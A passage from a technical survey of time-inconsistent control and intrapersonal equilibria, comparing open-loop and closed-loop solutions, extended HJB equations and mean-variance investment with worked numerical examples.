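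Its main example does have a simple solution. A state starts at 1 and changes at rate u between dates 0 and 1. The self at date t minimises the integral of u² from t to 1, plus t times the square of the final state. Earlier selves therefore care less about the final state, and the self at date 0 does not care about it at all.

In the open-loop equilibrium, the self at date t sets u equal to −t times the final state. The final state is then 2/3, and effort rises steadily from 0 to 2/3. (The paper prints a trigonometric solution because it omits a factor from its formula.) In the closed-loop equilibrium, the self at date 0 already makes an effort of about 0.16, and the final state is about 0.63. The self at date 0 makes this effort to spare its successors some work, but it has no such motive if it assumes that their effort is fixed.

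Qian (2026), in *Time inconsistent linear quadratic optimal control for mean field games*, extends closed-loop existence results by proving that an equilibrium exists in a linear-quadratic problem where the state is infinite-dimensional and its average across a large population affects the problem. The equations that characterise this equilibrium have a unique solution. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) takes a closed-loop approach to a game in which a leader announces a strategy to a follower. Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz observed in 1973 that the leader may later want to abandon such a strategy.

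### Fixed budgets and the choice of control variable

In some problems, every feasible plan satisfies the open-loop condition. He and Zhou show this with a discrete-time version of Strotz's problem, in which the selves choose amounts that must add up to a fixed budget. Suppose three selves share 8 units and the plan is to consume 1, 1 and 6. The first self takes the later selves' 7 units as fixed, so it can consume only 1. The other selves are in the same position, so no self has an alternative to its planned amount. The plan is therefore an open-loop equilibrium, and so is every other way of dividing the 8 units, even if all the selves dislike it.

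The difficulty disappears if each self chooses a fraction of what remains and the last self consumes the rest. If one self consumes more, its successors keep their fractions and consume less, so the budget still balances. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the selves' best fractions are one-half, two-thirds and 1. If selves 1 and 2 must choose fractions strictly between 0 and 1, the only open-loop equilibrium is therefore the same path as before, 4, 2.67 and 1.33.

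This is also the closed-loop equilibrium. He and Zhou note that a closed-loop equilibrium is also an open-loop one if its actions do not depend on the state. Here the best fractions are the same at every level of wealth, although the amounts vary with wealth.

The open-loop equilibrium of the debt example also changes if each self chooses what fraction of the debt to repay, rather than what amount. Self 1 chooses one-half. Self 0 takes that fraction as given and repays 1/2, as in the closed-loop equilibrium. When the selves chose amounts, self 0 repaid 1/3. The preferences and the possible repayments are the same in both versions.

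Other choices of control variable lead to other results. Suppose self 1 by default repays a share p of the debt it inherits, and its control is the amount by which it departs from this default. In the open-loop equilibrium, self 0 takes the departure as given and repays (1 + 2p)/(3 + 2p). This is 1/3 if p is 0, 3/7 if p is 1/4, and 1/2 if p is 1/2. In each case self 1 repays half of its debt. The results differ because p changes self 0's belief about how self 1 would respond to a deviation, and this belief is correct only when p is 1/2.

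At p = 1/2, self 1 has no reason to depart from the default, so its control is zero. More generally, He and Zhou state that a rule is a closed-loop equilibrium if and only if zero departure from it is an open-loop equilibrium. One can therefore turn any closed-loop problem into an open-loop one, but only after guessing the right rule.

In *Mixed Equilibrium Solution of Time-Inconsistent Stochastic LQ Problem*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2018) define a solution concept for the intermediate cases. Each solution combines a part that responds to the state with a part that does not, and open-loop and closed-loop equilibria are special cases.

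Closed-loop equilibria do not depend on the choice of control variable, because one can translate a rule for amounts into a rule for fractions without changing what any self does in any state. He and Zhou count this as a reason to prefer them, and add that closed-loop behavior is more natural in many problems, since a person whose wealth suddenly increases will probably consume more. Both points are persuasive when later selves can see the state, as they usually can when it is their own wealth.

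### Selves with unchanged tastes

Even selves that all want the same thing can end up with a poor plan. Suppose two selves each choose whether to act. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both act, 1 if neither acts, and 0 if only one acts.

| | Self 1 acts | Self 1 does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Self 0 acts | 2 | 0 |
| Self 0 does not act | 0 | 1 |

"Neither acts" is an open-loop equilibrium, because a self that acted alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. "Both act" is also an open-loop equilibrium, with a payoff of 2. But if self 1 can see what self 0 did, it will act whenever self 0 has acted. Self 0 foresees this and acts, so "both act" is the only subgame-perfect outcome. The selves' preferences don't conflict, so the worse equilibrium is a failure of coordination.

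*Optimality, Equilibrium, and Curb Sets in Decision Problems Without Commitment* (Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, 2019) considers a decision maker with a separate self for each possible history, where all the selves have the same preferences. It proves that a plan is subgame perfect if and only if it is optimal after every history. Any plan that is optimal from the start is a Nash equilibrium between the selves, but some Nash equilibria are not optimal.

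In one of their examples, a person can earn 1 in each of two periods by taking action a, or nothing by taking action b. Suppose that self 0 takes b, and that self 1's strategy is to take a after b but b after a. The total is 1. It would still be 1 if self 0 switched to a, because self 1 would then take b, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because after a, self 1 would do better to take a than to follow its strategy. The equilibrium depends on self 1 responding to the past. If self 1's action were fixed whatever self 0 did, each self would take a.

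The proof compares a subgame-perfect plan with any other plan. If the other plan differs only in the first few periods, one can restore the subgame-perfect actions one period at a time, starting with the last change. Each step leaves the person at least as well off, because no self can gain by deviating alone when all later selves follow the subgame-perfect plan. The subgame-perfect plan is therefore at least as good as the other plan.

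To extend this argument to plans that differ forever, Herings and colleagues assume that payoffs are continuous, which roughly means that changes in the very distant future make little difference. Discounting usually ensures this. Without continuity, the theorem can fail. Suppose a person gets 1 if every self acts, forever, and 0 otherwise. The plan in which no self ever acts, whatever has happened before, is subgame perfect because no self can gain by acting alone, yet always acting would be better.

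### Forgetting earlier choices

So far, a self with unchanged tastes could avoid bad coordination because its successors would see what it had done. A person who forgets earlier choices lacks this advantage. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, suppose that self 1 cannot remember whether self 0 acted. Self 1 must then make the same choice in both cases, so "neither acts" remains an equilibrium even if the selves can use any strategy that their memory allows.

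*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) studies problems in which tastes stay the same but memory fails. In the main example, a person can take a payoff of 3 at once or play a game of chance. If she plays, she sees the result of a coin toss and can then leave with 2 or continue. If she continues, she forgets the toss and must choose left or right. Left pays 5 after heads, right pays 6 after tails, and the wrong choice pays nothing.

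The best plan is to play, leave after heads, continue after tails and then choose right, which is worth 4 on average. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein argued that this plan is time-inconsistent, because after heads the player would rather continue and choose left, for a payoff of 5.

Battigalli replies that she cannot carry out this change of mind, because once she has continued, she no longer remembers the toss or the new plan. Under the original plan she continues only after tails, so she will believe that the toss was tails and choose right, which pays nothing after heads. So she does better to leave with 2.

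Battigalli calls a plan constrained time-consistent if it passes a test in which the person, when considering a deviation, must expect to follow the original plan at every later point where she could not tell that she had deviated. This is close to the open-loop assumption that later actions stay fixed, but the reason is her lack of information.

Every optimal plan passes the test, but so do some worse ones. In the example, she could plan to continue after heads, leave after tails, and choose left whenever she continues. This plan is worth only 3.5. After tails she would not want to continue, because she would later believe that the toss was heads and choose left. No single self can switch to the better plan, because that requires changing her actions at several points together.

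Battigalli relates constrained time consistency to equilibria between selves, with one self for each situation that the person can distinguish. If she never faces the same situation twice without noticing, these are Nash equilibria of a game in which all selves have the same payoffs. A plan is constrained time-consistent if and only if it remains such an equilibrium no matter what she would do in situations that the plan never reaches. If she has perfect recall, only optimal plans are constrained time-consistent.

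These results assume that the person remembers her original plan even when she forgets what she did. Battigalli also compares a forgetful person to a team whose members share a goal but cannot communicate fully. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had illustrated this idea with partners in bridge. A team member who cannot observe a partner's deviation cannot respond to it. But in Strotz's consumption problem, a self does not need to remember what earlier selves consumed, because it can see how much of the stock is left.

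## Closed-loop equilibrium in continuous time

In most of the examples so far, each self controls a whole period, so its choice affects what later selves inherit. In continuous time, each self controls only an instant, which is too short for its choice to have any effect. If someone who consumes 40 units a year raises the rate to 60 at a single instant, total consumption for the year stays the same. No self could then gain or lose by deviating alone, so every plan would count as an equilibrium, even a plan never to consume anything.

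Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, took a remedy from Robert Aumann's model of perfect competition, which has a continuum of traders. No single trader can move prices, but a small group can, roughly in proportion to its size. Ekeland and Lazrak similarly let the self at date t act together with its immediate successors, up to date t + ε, and then let ε shrink to zero.

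### The short-interval definition

Let û be a closed-loop plan, and let J(t, x; û) be its value from state x by the preferences of the self at date t. Suppose this self takes some action a until date t + ε, and later selves then apply û to whatever state they find. The plan is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, for every date t, every state x and every available action a,

lim sup, as ε → 0, of [J(t, x; a until t + ε, then û) − J(t, x; û)] / ε ≤ 0.

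The numerator is the gain from deviating, and dividing by ε gives the gain per unit of time. The lim sup is the ordinary limit whenever that limit exists. The condition means that no self in any state has a deviation whose gain per unit of time stays positive as the deviation becomes shorter.

Without dividing by ε, the condition would rule out nothing, because the gain from any deviation shrinks to zero with ε. In an example below, a person with 100 units left should consume at a rate of 41.7 a year. Consuming at a rate of 60 for one day lowers the value of the plan by about 0.0002, and doing so for an hour lowers it by even less. But in both cases, the loss divided by the length of the deviation is about 0.075 per year.

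Unlike in Strotz's version, a self can leave more or less to its successors during its short interval, and it takes their responses into account.

In *A General Theory of Markovian Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems*, Björk and Murgoci extended this approach to states that change at random. In later work, Björk and colleagues let the deviating self follow any rule during the interval, whereas Ekeland and Lazrak had it choose a single action. He and Zhou point out that this makes no difference, because only the action at the start of the interval affects the limit. They also note that the test allows a profitable deviation if its gain is ε², which has led to stricter definitions.

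Because the condition covers every state, it is the continuous-time counterpart of subgame perfection. A weaker version covers only the states that the plan can reach from a given start. He and Zhou describe an investor who wants to maximise median final wealth. Some of this investor's plans are equilibria from one level of initial wealth but not from others.

### How the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation changes

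The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation is the standard tool for control problems in continuous time. It is the counterpart of backward induction and relates the value of a state now to its value a moment later. It requires an extra term when preferences depend on the date from which a self evaluates the future.

Suppose a person has wealth x, earns interest at rate r and consumes at rate c, so wealth changes at rate rx − c. The self at date τ weights utility at a later date s by φ(s − τ), with φ(0) = 1. The horizon ends at date T, and any wealth left then has no value. Let ĉ(t, x) be a candidate consumption rule.

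The derivation keeps the evaluating date τ separate from the current date t. Let W(τ; t, x) be the value, by the weights of self τ, of all utility from date t onwards if wealth at t is x and all selves follow ĉ:

W(τ; t, x) = ∫ φ(s − τ) · u(ĉ(s, x(s))) ds, taken from t to T.

When a self evaluates its own future, the two dates coincide, so the equilibrium value is V(t, x) = W(t; t, x).

Now let self t consume at some rate c until t + ε. It gets utility of about ε · u(c) and leaves wealth of about x + ε(rx − c). It values what follows by its own weights, so its total is about

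ε · u(c) + W(t; t + ε, x + ε(rx − c)).

If it had followed ĉ, it would have got W(t; t, x). Subtracting this, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink gives the gain per unit of time:

u(c) + ∂W/∂t + (rx − c) · ∂W/∂x, evaluated at τ = t.

This expression is zero if c is the equilibrium rate. The rule is therefore an equilibrium if no other c makes the expression positive, that is, if its maximum over c is zero.

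The last step is to replace W with V. When t increases in V(t, x), both dates in W move, so ∂V/∂t = ∂W/∂t + ∂W/∂τ. Differentiating the integral shows that ∂W/∂τ is minus the integral of φ′(s − t) · u, where φ′ is the slope of the discount function. The condition becomes

max over c of { u(c) + ∂V/∂t + (rx − c) · ∂V/∂x } + ∫ φ′(s − t) · u(ĉ(s, x(s))) ds = 0,

with the integral again taken from t to T. The best c is the one at which marginal utility equals ∂V/∂x, the value of a little more wealth.

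With exponential discounting at rate ρ, φ′ is −ρφ, so the integral is −ρV and the formula is the ordinary HJB equation. With any other discount function, the integral is a term that the ordinary equation lacks. Ekeland and Lazrak call it non-local because it depends on the whole future path, not only on V near the current date and state.

The extra term removes the part of the change in V that arises because a different self is evaluating the future. As time passes, future utility comes closer and each new self gives it more weight. The current self keeps its own weights, so it does not benefit from this part of the change.

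Ekeland and Lazrak also divide the term by −V to obtain an effective discount rate. This is an average of the discount rates at all delays, weighted by each delay's contribution to V.

### Why one equation becomes a system

In the exponential case, V is the only unknown function. Otherwise, the extra term involves utility at every later date, and V is only one weighted sum of those utilities. Each later date s therefore needs its own function, which gives the utility that a person with wealth x at date t can expect at s. Each function has its own equation, which requires that the expectation not change on average while all selves follow the rule. These equations depend on the rule, which comes from the maximisation in the equation for V. But that equation contains the expected utilities, so one must solve all the equations together.

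An example from the previous section leads to a small system. A state x starts at 1 and changes at rate a between dates 0 and 1. The self at date t minimises the integral of a² from t to 1, plus t times the square of the final state. If all selves choose a = −k(t) · x, the squared final state is q(t) · x² for some function q, and in equilibrium the cost to self t is k(t) · x².

If every self gave the squared final state the same weight, k would satisfy k′ = k² and one could solve for it alone. Here the weight rises with the evaluating date, which adds a term:

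k′ = k² + q, and q′ = 2qk.

Solving both equations backwards from k(1) = q(1) = 1 gives k(0) = 0.16 and q(0) = 0.39. The effort at date 0 is k(0), and the final state is the square root of q(0). Both match the closed-loop values given earlier.

Björk and colleagues derive a system for a much wider class of problems, in which the state drifts at rate μ and random shocks of size σ disturb it. Both may depend on the action a. For any smooth function F of date and state, the average rate of change under action a is

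AᵃF = ∂F/∂t + μ · ∂F/∂x + ½σ² · ∂²F/∂x².

The last term appears because shocks change the average of a curved function even if they average zero themselves.

In the simplest version of their model, a self in state x wants to maximise E[F(x, X)] + G(x, E[X]), where X is the final state and E denotes expected value. Preferences can change for two reasons. First, F and G depend on the current state x, which acts as a moving reference point. Second, G may be non-linear in the expected value E[X], as in mean-variance investment.

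Let f(t, x; y) be the expected value of F(y, X) when the reference point stays fixed at y, and let g(t, x) be the expected final state, both under the rule û. Then V(t, x) = f(t, x; x) + G(x, g(t, x)). The extended HJB system is

- max over a of { AᵃV − [Aᵃf(t, x; x) − Aᵃf(t, x; y)] − [AᵃG(x, g) − G′(x, g) · Aᵃg] } = 0, with y set equal to x after taking derivatives;
- Aᵃf(t, x; y) = 0 for every y, and Aᵃg = 0, when a is the action that û prescribes;
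- at the final date, f = F(y, x), g = x and V = F(x, x) + G(x, x).

Here G′ is the derivative of G with respect to the expected value. The bracket with f removes the change in value that comes only from the moving reference point. The bracket with G removes the change that occurs because later selves apply G to their own updated expectations. If F does not depend on the reference point and there is no G, both brackets are zero and the ordinary HJB equation remains.

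Björk and colleagues present their derivation as informal. They then prove a verification theorem, which states that if the system has a sufficiently smooth solution and the maximising actions form an admissible rule, that rule is an equilibrium and V is its value. They left the converse as a conjecture. *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* (2016) proves it under regularity assumptions, so every sufficiently smooth equilibrium satisfies the system. Proving that a solution exists is a separate and harder problem.

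### Logarithmic utility

With logarithmic utility and no bequest, one can solve the equation by hand. If each self consumes a share of wealth that depends only on the date, V has the form A(t) · ln x + B(t), as in discrete time. The best rate of consumption equates marginal utility, 1/c, with the marginal value of wealth, A(t)/x, so c = x/A(t).

To find A, collect the terms in the HJB equation that multiply ln x. Current utility contributes 1, and ∂V/∂t contributes A′(t). Utility at every later date also contains ln x, so the extra term contributes the integral of φ′, which is φ(T − t) − 1. The sum must be zero, so

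A′(t) = −φ(T − t), with A(T) = 0.

A(t) is therefore the integral of the discount function from 0 to the remaining time, T − t, and the equilibrium rate of consumption is wealth divided by A(t).

With φ(s) = 1/(1 + s) and ten years left, the integral is ln 11, or about 2.40, so the person consumes at a yearly rate of 1/2.40, or 0.42, of wealth. With five years left, the rate is 1/ln 6, or 0.56.

A committed agent would begin at the same rate but then slow down much more. Suppose the stock is 100 units and earns no interest. After five years, the committed agent has 25.3 units left and consumes 7.0 a year, while the sophisticated agent has 9.4 left and consumes 5.2 a year. As in discrete time, a naive agent follows the same path as the sophisticated one. Ekeland and Lazrak state that this happens only with logarithmic utility.

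The interest rate does not appear in the formula. In the version by Björk and colleagues, the person can also buy a risky stock and values final wealth. If the person values the logarithm of final wealth, this adds φ(T − t) to A(t). In the ten-year example, it lowers the initial consumption rate slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40 of wealth. Whatever the discount function, the share of wealth in the stock is the stock's expected return above the interest rate, divided by the variance of its return. With an excess return of 3 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the share is 75 percent.

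Ekeland and Lazrak also cover power utility. They consider a discount function that drops to a fraction β of its exponential value after a short delay, and they let the delay shrink to zero. In this continuous-time version of beta–delta discounting with an infinite horizon, there is an equilibrium in which the person always consumes the same share of wealth,

[ρ + r(θ − 1)] / (β + θ − 1),

provided that both parts of the fraction are positive. With β = 0.7, θ = 2 and r = ρ = 5 percent, the share is 5.9 percent a year. A naive agent would consume slightly more, 6.0 percent, as in discrete time.

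Björk and colleagues prove that if a problem in their framework has an equilibrium, there is an ordinary, time-consistent problem with the same solution and value. They regard the result as mostly theoretical, because writing down the equivalent problem requires already knowing the equilibrium.

### Dividing time into short periods

Pollak's 1968 procedure gives each self full control over a short period and then shrinks the periods to zero, so it avoids the question of what a self can achieve in a single instant.

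The logarithmic example shows how the limit emerges. A self with R years left and control over the next Δ years leaves its successor a share 1 − ln(1 + Δ)/ln(1 + R) of the stock. Applying this formula repeatedly to 100 units over ten years gives the following amounts.

| Time each self controls | Units left after five years |
|---|---|
| Ten years (full commitment) | 25.3 |
| One year | 14.6 |
| One month | 9.9 |
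| Limit as the period shrinks to zero | 9.4 |

The initial rate of consumption is 0.42 of the stock in every row. The paths differ because a self with a longer period can carry out more of its plan to slow down before a new self takes over. The last row is the same as the short-interval equilibrium.

Yong (2012), in *Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control Problems and the Equilibrium HJB Equation*, applies the method to states with random shocks. Each player controls the state during one period and then passes it on to the next player. Players use their own discount weights to value costs after their period, even though later players with different weights will control the state then. As the longest period shrinks to zero, the limiting value satisfies what Yong calls the equilibrium HJB equation. Yong proves that this equation is well-posed if actions do not affect the size of the shocks.

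Two related papers use the same construction. *Time-Inconsistent Recursive Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2016) applies it to recursive costs, where a plan's current cost may depend on its future costs. Its convergence argument is only formal at first but becomes rigorous when the equilibrium HJB equation is well-posed. *A Deterministic Linear Quadratic Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control Problem* (2012) covers problems without shocks and gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium control to exist.

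The two definitions agree in an important class of problems. He and Zhou report that Wei and coauthors proved this in 2017 for preferences that depend on the evaluating date but not on the current state. The main conditions are that actions do not affect the size of the shocks and that the shocks disturb the state in every direction. Under these and some further conditions, the equilibria of the divided games converge to the same limit however the horizon is divided, and that limit is also an equilibrium under the short-interval definition.

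*Optimal Controls for Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022) shows that a smooth solution of its equilibrium HJB equation gives a solution of the extended system of Björk and colleagues, along with the equilibrium rule.

These results leave out many economic problems. The theorem does not cover standard portfolio choice, because an investor who buys more of a risky stock increases the shocks to wealth. It also does not cover the logarithmic example, which has no shocks, but direct calculation shows that the two methods agree there. When He and Zhou wrote their survey in 2021, it was unknown whether the equilibria of the divided games converge in general.

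Dividing time causes a further difficulty if preferences depend on the current state. A self that controls a whole month keeps the reference point it had at the start. Its best action on the twentieth therefore depends on both the current state and the state on the first, so the equilibrium is no longer a Markov policy.

### Preferences that depend on the current state

In *Here, there and everywhere*, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026) develop a theory for preferences in which the current state enters each self's payoffs as a reference point. For example, an investor's aversion to risk may depend on current wealth, or people may measure success against a target that moves with their own performance.

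Their definition of equilibrium also uses short deviations. For any tolerance η above zero, there must be a length of time, the same for all dates and all deviations, such that no shorter deviation gains more than η per unit of time. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo show that this definition implies the condition of Björk and colleagues along the path of the state.

Let f(t, x; y) again be the value of following the equilibrium rule when the reference point is fixed at y, now including payoffs before the final date. The equilibrium value is V(t, x) = f(t, x; x). An action that raises the state changes V both by improving the person's position and by moving the reference point that later selves will use. The current self cares only about the improvement in position. In choosing its action, it therefore values a higher state at

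∂V/∂x − ∂f/∂y, evaluated at y = x,

instead of the usual ∂V/∂x.

Suppose a runner wants to be as much fitter as possible at the end of the season than she is now. Training at intensity a raises her fitness at rate a and costs her a² per unit of time. In equilibrium V is one-quarter of the time left, whatever her current fitness, so ∂V/∂x is zero. Judging by ∂V/∂x alone, she would not train at all, because being fitter also raises the standard for her later selves. But ∂f/∂y is −1, since raising the reference point by one unit lowers her measured improvement by one. The corrected value of fitness is therefore 1, and she trains at intensity 1/2. (Her selves agree about training in this example, because the reference point only subtracts a constant from the payoff. They would generally disagree if it also affected how much they disliked risk.)

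Random shocks move the state and the reference point together, which requires further corrections. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo therefore follow three quantities along the random path of the state: the equilibrium value and the first and second derivatives of f with respect to the reference point. Each satisfies a backward stochastic differential equation, which is solved from a known final value back to the present using only the information the person has at each moment.

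They prove that an equilibrium gives a solution of this system and that a solution gives an equilibrium. They present the system as not needing smooth solutions of the extended HJB equations, but both theorems still assume a smooth equilibrium value. The theory also assumes that actions affect only the drift of the state, not the size of the shocks.

Adding time as a state variable lets the same theory include discounting that depends on the evaluation date. The date at which a self evaluates its future then becomes part of the reference point. Because time advances at a constant rate without random shocks, the corrections for shocks disappear, leaving only the effect of the moving evaluation date. In the consumption problem, this effect is the integral of φ′.

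## Open-loop equilibrium in continuous time and a comparison on investment

The short-interval test lets later selves apply their rule to whatever state they find. *Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control* (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2011) also has the present self alter the control over a short interval, but later selves then take the same actions they would have taken without that change.

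### Holding the later control process fixed

A control process u* gives an action for each date and each course of random events up to that date. Let self t add an amount v to the control from t until t + ε, and write u(t, ε, v) for the altered process. After t + ε it is identical to u*. Let X*(t) be the state to which u* leads, and J the cost that self t wants to keep low. The process u* is an open-loop equilibrium if, for every date t and every v,

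lim inf, as ε → 0, of [J(t, X*(t); u(t, ε, v)) − J(t, X*(t); u*)] / ε ≥ 0.

As in discrete time, the test covers only the states that the plan reaches from a given start.

Hu and colleagues study linear-quadratic problems with random shocks, in which both the drift of the state and the size of the shocks may depend on the control. When the state is a single number, self t minimises

½E[∫ (QX² + Ru²) ds + G·X(T)²] − ½h·(E[X(T)])² − (κ·X(t) + m)·E[X(T)],

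where the integral runs from t to T, and Q, R and G are not negative. Without the last two terms this would be an ordinary control problem. The term with h allows the cost to include a variance, and the term with κ makes preferences depend on the current state. Either can make plans inconsistent.

Because the later controls stay fixed, one can use the method behind the maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s for ordinary control problems. One replaces the control briefly by something else, a "spike", and traces the effect on the cost. If later controls do not react, the disturbance to the state simply follows the original linear equation. Its random part is of order √ε and its predictable part of order ε. The change in cost is then

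ε · [Λ·v + ½H·v²], plus terms that shrink faster than ε.

Λ is the marginal cost of the control. H is never negative under the assumptions above, so a large v cannot lower the cost if a small one does not. If Λ is zero, no deviation of either sign lowers the cost. He and Zhou point out that the spike method fails for closed-loop equilibria, because the disturbed state then also changes the later controls.

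### One backward equation for each self

To find Λ, one needs the marginal cost of the state. Let p(s; t) be the amount that a little more of the state at date s adds to the cost, by the preferences of self t and with later controls fixed. Its value at the final date follows from the cost formula:

p(T; t) = G·X(T) − h·E[X(T)] − κ·X(t) − m,

where E is the expectation at date t. A backward stochastic differential equation carries this value back to earlier dates. Its solution also includes a second quantity, k, which measures how strongly p reacts to each random shock. If B and D measure the effect of the control on the drift and on the shocks, then

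Λ(s; t) = R·u(s) + B·p(s; t) + D·k(s; t).

The equation for the state runs forward from a known initial value, and the equation for p runs backward from the final time. They have to be solved together, because the control depends on p, and the final value of p depends on the final state, which depends on the control.

In an ordinary problem, h and κ are zero, so p(T; t) is the same for all selves and one backward equation is enough. Here the final value contains the expectation and the state at date t, so each self has its own equation. Hu and colleagues call this family a flow of forward-backward equations. The equilibrium condition, Λ(t; t) = 0, uses each self's equation only at that self's own date.

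In general, nobody knows when such a flow has a solution. But if the state is a single number and all coefficients are known functions of time, Hu and colleagues reduce the flow to four ordinary differential equations by guessing that p is linear in the state at date s, its expectation at date t, and the state at date t. Two of the four equations form a coupled Riccati system, and the resulting control is linear in the state.

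### When there is only one open-loop equilibrium

The first paper showed that the condition on Λ is sufficient. Its sequel with the same main title, *Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control* (Hu, Jin and Zhou, 2015), proved that it is also necessary at almost every date. This was difficult because the definition of equilibrium involves only self t's expectation of the average of Λ over a short interval. The proof had to show that if this expected average tends to zero at almost every date as the interval shrinks, Λ itself must be zero.

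An exact condition let them prove uniqueness. If the state is a single number, the coefficients are known functions of time, and the four differential equations have a solution, then the linear control is the only open-loop equilibrium. This holds among all controls, linear or nonlinear, whose squares have a finite expected total.

The proof takes any other equilibrium and subtracts from its p and k the linear expressions that the guess would give. The differences satisfy a backward equation with a final value of zero. Hu and colleagues show that, over a short enough period before T, the size of the difference in p is at most half of itself, so it must be zero. They then repeat the argument period by period, back to the start. Since both differences are zero, the other equilibrium must follow the same linear formula.

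A second theorem covers mean-variance investment when the reward for risk varies randomly. It assumes that the interest rate is a known function of time and that the investor can trade enough stocks to hedge every source of risk. The proof again uses the difference between two equilibria. After a change of probabilities, the current value of part of this difference equals its expected future value. That part is certain to be zero at the final date, so it is zero at every earlier date too.

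Hu and colleagues treat uniqueness as a test of a definition, since a definition that allows many solutions may be too weak. But a definition can pass this test in one class of problems and still be too weak in another. According to *Equilibrium controls in time inconsistent stochastic linear quadratic problems*, when preferences are time-consistent, a closed-loop equilibrium is optimal but an open-loop one need not be.

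For example, suppose a state starts at 0 and moves at rate u for one year, and every self wants to minimise the integral of u² minus twice the square of the final state. Doing nothing is an open-loop equilibrium, because an effort v that lasts for a short time ε adds εv² to the total and subtracts only 2ε²v². Yet a steady effort of 1 all year would give a total of −1 instead of 0, and larger steady efforts would lower it further. Hu and colleagues exclude this case by not allowing a negative weight on the squared state.

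### Consumption and investment with any discount function

Hamaguchi (2019), in *Time-inconsistent consumption-investment problems in incomplete markets under general discount functions*, reaches uniqueness in another way. An investor receives a random income, chooses how much to consume, and can trade some of the stocks in the market but perhaps not all of them. The interest rate may also be random. Self t maximises the expected value of

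∫ λ₁(t, s)·U₁(c(s)) ds + λ₂(t, T)·U₂(final wealth),

where c is consumption and final wealth includes a possible lump-sum payment. The discount functions λ₁ and λ₂ can be any continuous positive functions that equal 1 at zero delay. Hamaguchi proves that finding an open-loop equilibrium is equivalent to solving an ordinary, time-consistent problem. Uniqueness follows, among plans that meet some technical conditions.

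The ordinary problem can be read off from the present self's choice. Suppose for simplicity that the interest rate is zero. If self t consumes a little more for a moment, later consumption and later investments stay as they were, so only final wealth falls. In equilibrium, then,

U₁′(c(t)) = λ₂(t, T) · E[U₂′(final wealth)].

Dividing both sides by λ₂(t, T) gives the condition for maximising the expected value of

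∫ U₁(c(s)) / λ₂(s, T) ds + U₂(final wealth).

The weights in this objective do not depend on which self is judging, so no inconsistency remains. The function λ₁ has dropped out, as the weight on later effort did in the debt example.

Suppose a person has 100 units, ten years, no income and no risk. Both utility functions are −exp(−c), and the weight on utility s years ahead is 1/(1 + s). In the open-loop equilibrium, consumption falls from 10.0 units a year at the start to 7.6 at the end, and 7.6 units remain. Under the plan the first self would commit to, consumption falls from 10.8 to 8.4, and 8.4 units remain.

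Hamaguchi's ordinary problem can be written down without already knowing the equilibrium, unlike the one that Björk and colleagues matched with each equilibrium. But this requires the odd assumption that a self who overspends expects its successors to keep consuming as planned and let the whole loss fall on final wealth.

### An investor whose caution depends on wealth

Mean-variance investment shows how much the choice of equilibrium can matter. Suppose the interest rate is zero and a stock has volatility σ and Sharpe ratio S (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by σ). Let u be σ times the dollars invested in the stock, so u is the size of the shocks to wealth. Wealth then grows at an average rate of S·u.

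First suppose that every self minimises half the variance of final wealth minus a fixed number m times its expected value. Both equilibria then have the investor hold mS/σ dollars of stock at every date and every level of wealth. Someone with a million dollars would hold no more stock than someone with a thousand. In 2014 Tomas Björk, Agatha Murgoci and Xun Yu Zhou studied a more plausible investor, for whom the weight on expected wealth rises with current wealth x. Such a self minimises

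½ · variance − κ·x · expected final wealth.

For the open-loop equilibrium, the condition Λ(t; t) = 0 becomes k = κS·x, where k is the response of expected final wealth to a shock today. Let a(t) be expected final wealth per dollar of wealth at date t. A shock of size u then changes expected final wealth by a(t)·u, so u = κS·x/a(t). It follows that a(t) grows by κS² for each additional year that remains, and that

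u = κS·x / [1 + κS²·(T − t)].

This is the formula of Hu and colleagues for the case of a zero interest rate and a constant Sharpe ratio.

In the closed-loop equilibrium, u is also proportional to wealth, so write u = c(t)·x. Let b(t) be the expected square of final wealth for an investor who has one dollar at date t. If a self changes its investment for a moment, its successors invest their usual share of whatever wealth results. Applying the short-interval test gives

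κS·a = b·c + S·(b − a²).

Because a and b depend on c at all later dates, this is an integral equation, and one can solve it numerically backwards from c(T) = κS. Hu and colleagues checked that the open-loop formula does not satisfy the integral equation that Björk, Murgoci and Zhou found.

Suppose the stock returns 8 percent a year more than the bank, with a volatility of 20 percent, so S = 0.4, and let κ = ½. Both investors end up with all their wealth in the stock, but they get there differently.

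| Years left | Share in stock, open-loop | Share in stock, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | 56% | 32% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The gap comes from what a self expects later selves to do with an extra dollar. In the open-loop equilibrium, they hold the same number of dollars in stock as they would without it, so the extra dollar stays in the bank and is still one dollar at the end. In the closed-loop equilibrium, they invest part of it. With ten years left, the extra dollar becomes 1.55 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

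This raises both the reward and the risk of investing today. The reward, on the left of the closed-loop condition, is 55 percent higher than if the extra dollar stayed in the bank. But later investment also magnifies today's gains and losses (the term b·c), and because the stock raises wealth on average, later selves have more money to take risks with (the term S·(b − a²)). In this example the two kinds of risk outweigh the higher reward, so the closed-loop investor holds less stock.

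Zeyu He's *Equilibrium strategies for Mean-variance problem* (2018) describes the open-loop investor as following a fixed recipe and the closed-loop investor as following a flexible one. Even with the fixed recipe, later selves buy more stock if a chance rise in the stock price makes them richer. They would not change their stock holdings in response if the same gain came from the present self's deviation.

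An investor starts with one dollar, has a ten-year horizon, and wants to maximize the mean minus the variance, with κ = ½. The results for this first self are as follows.

| | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed plan | 2.98 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Closed-loop equilibrium | 1.55 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
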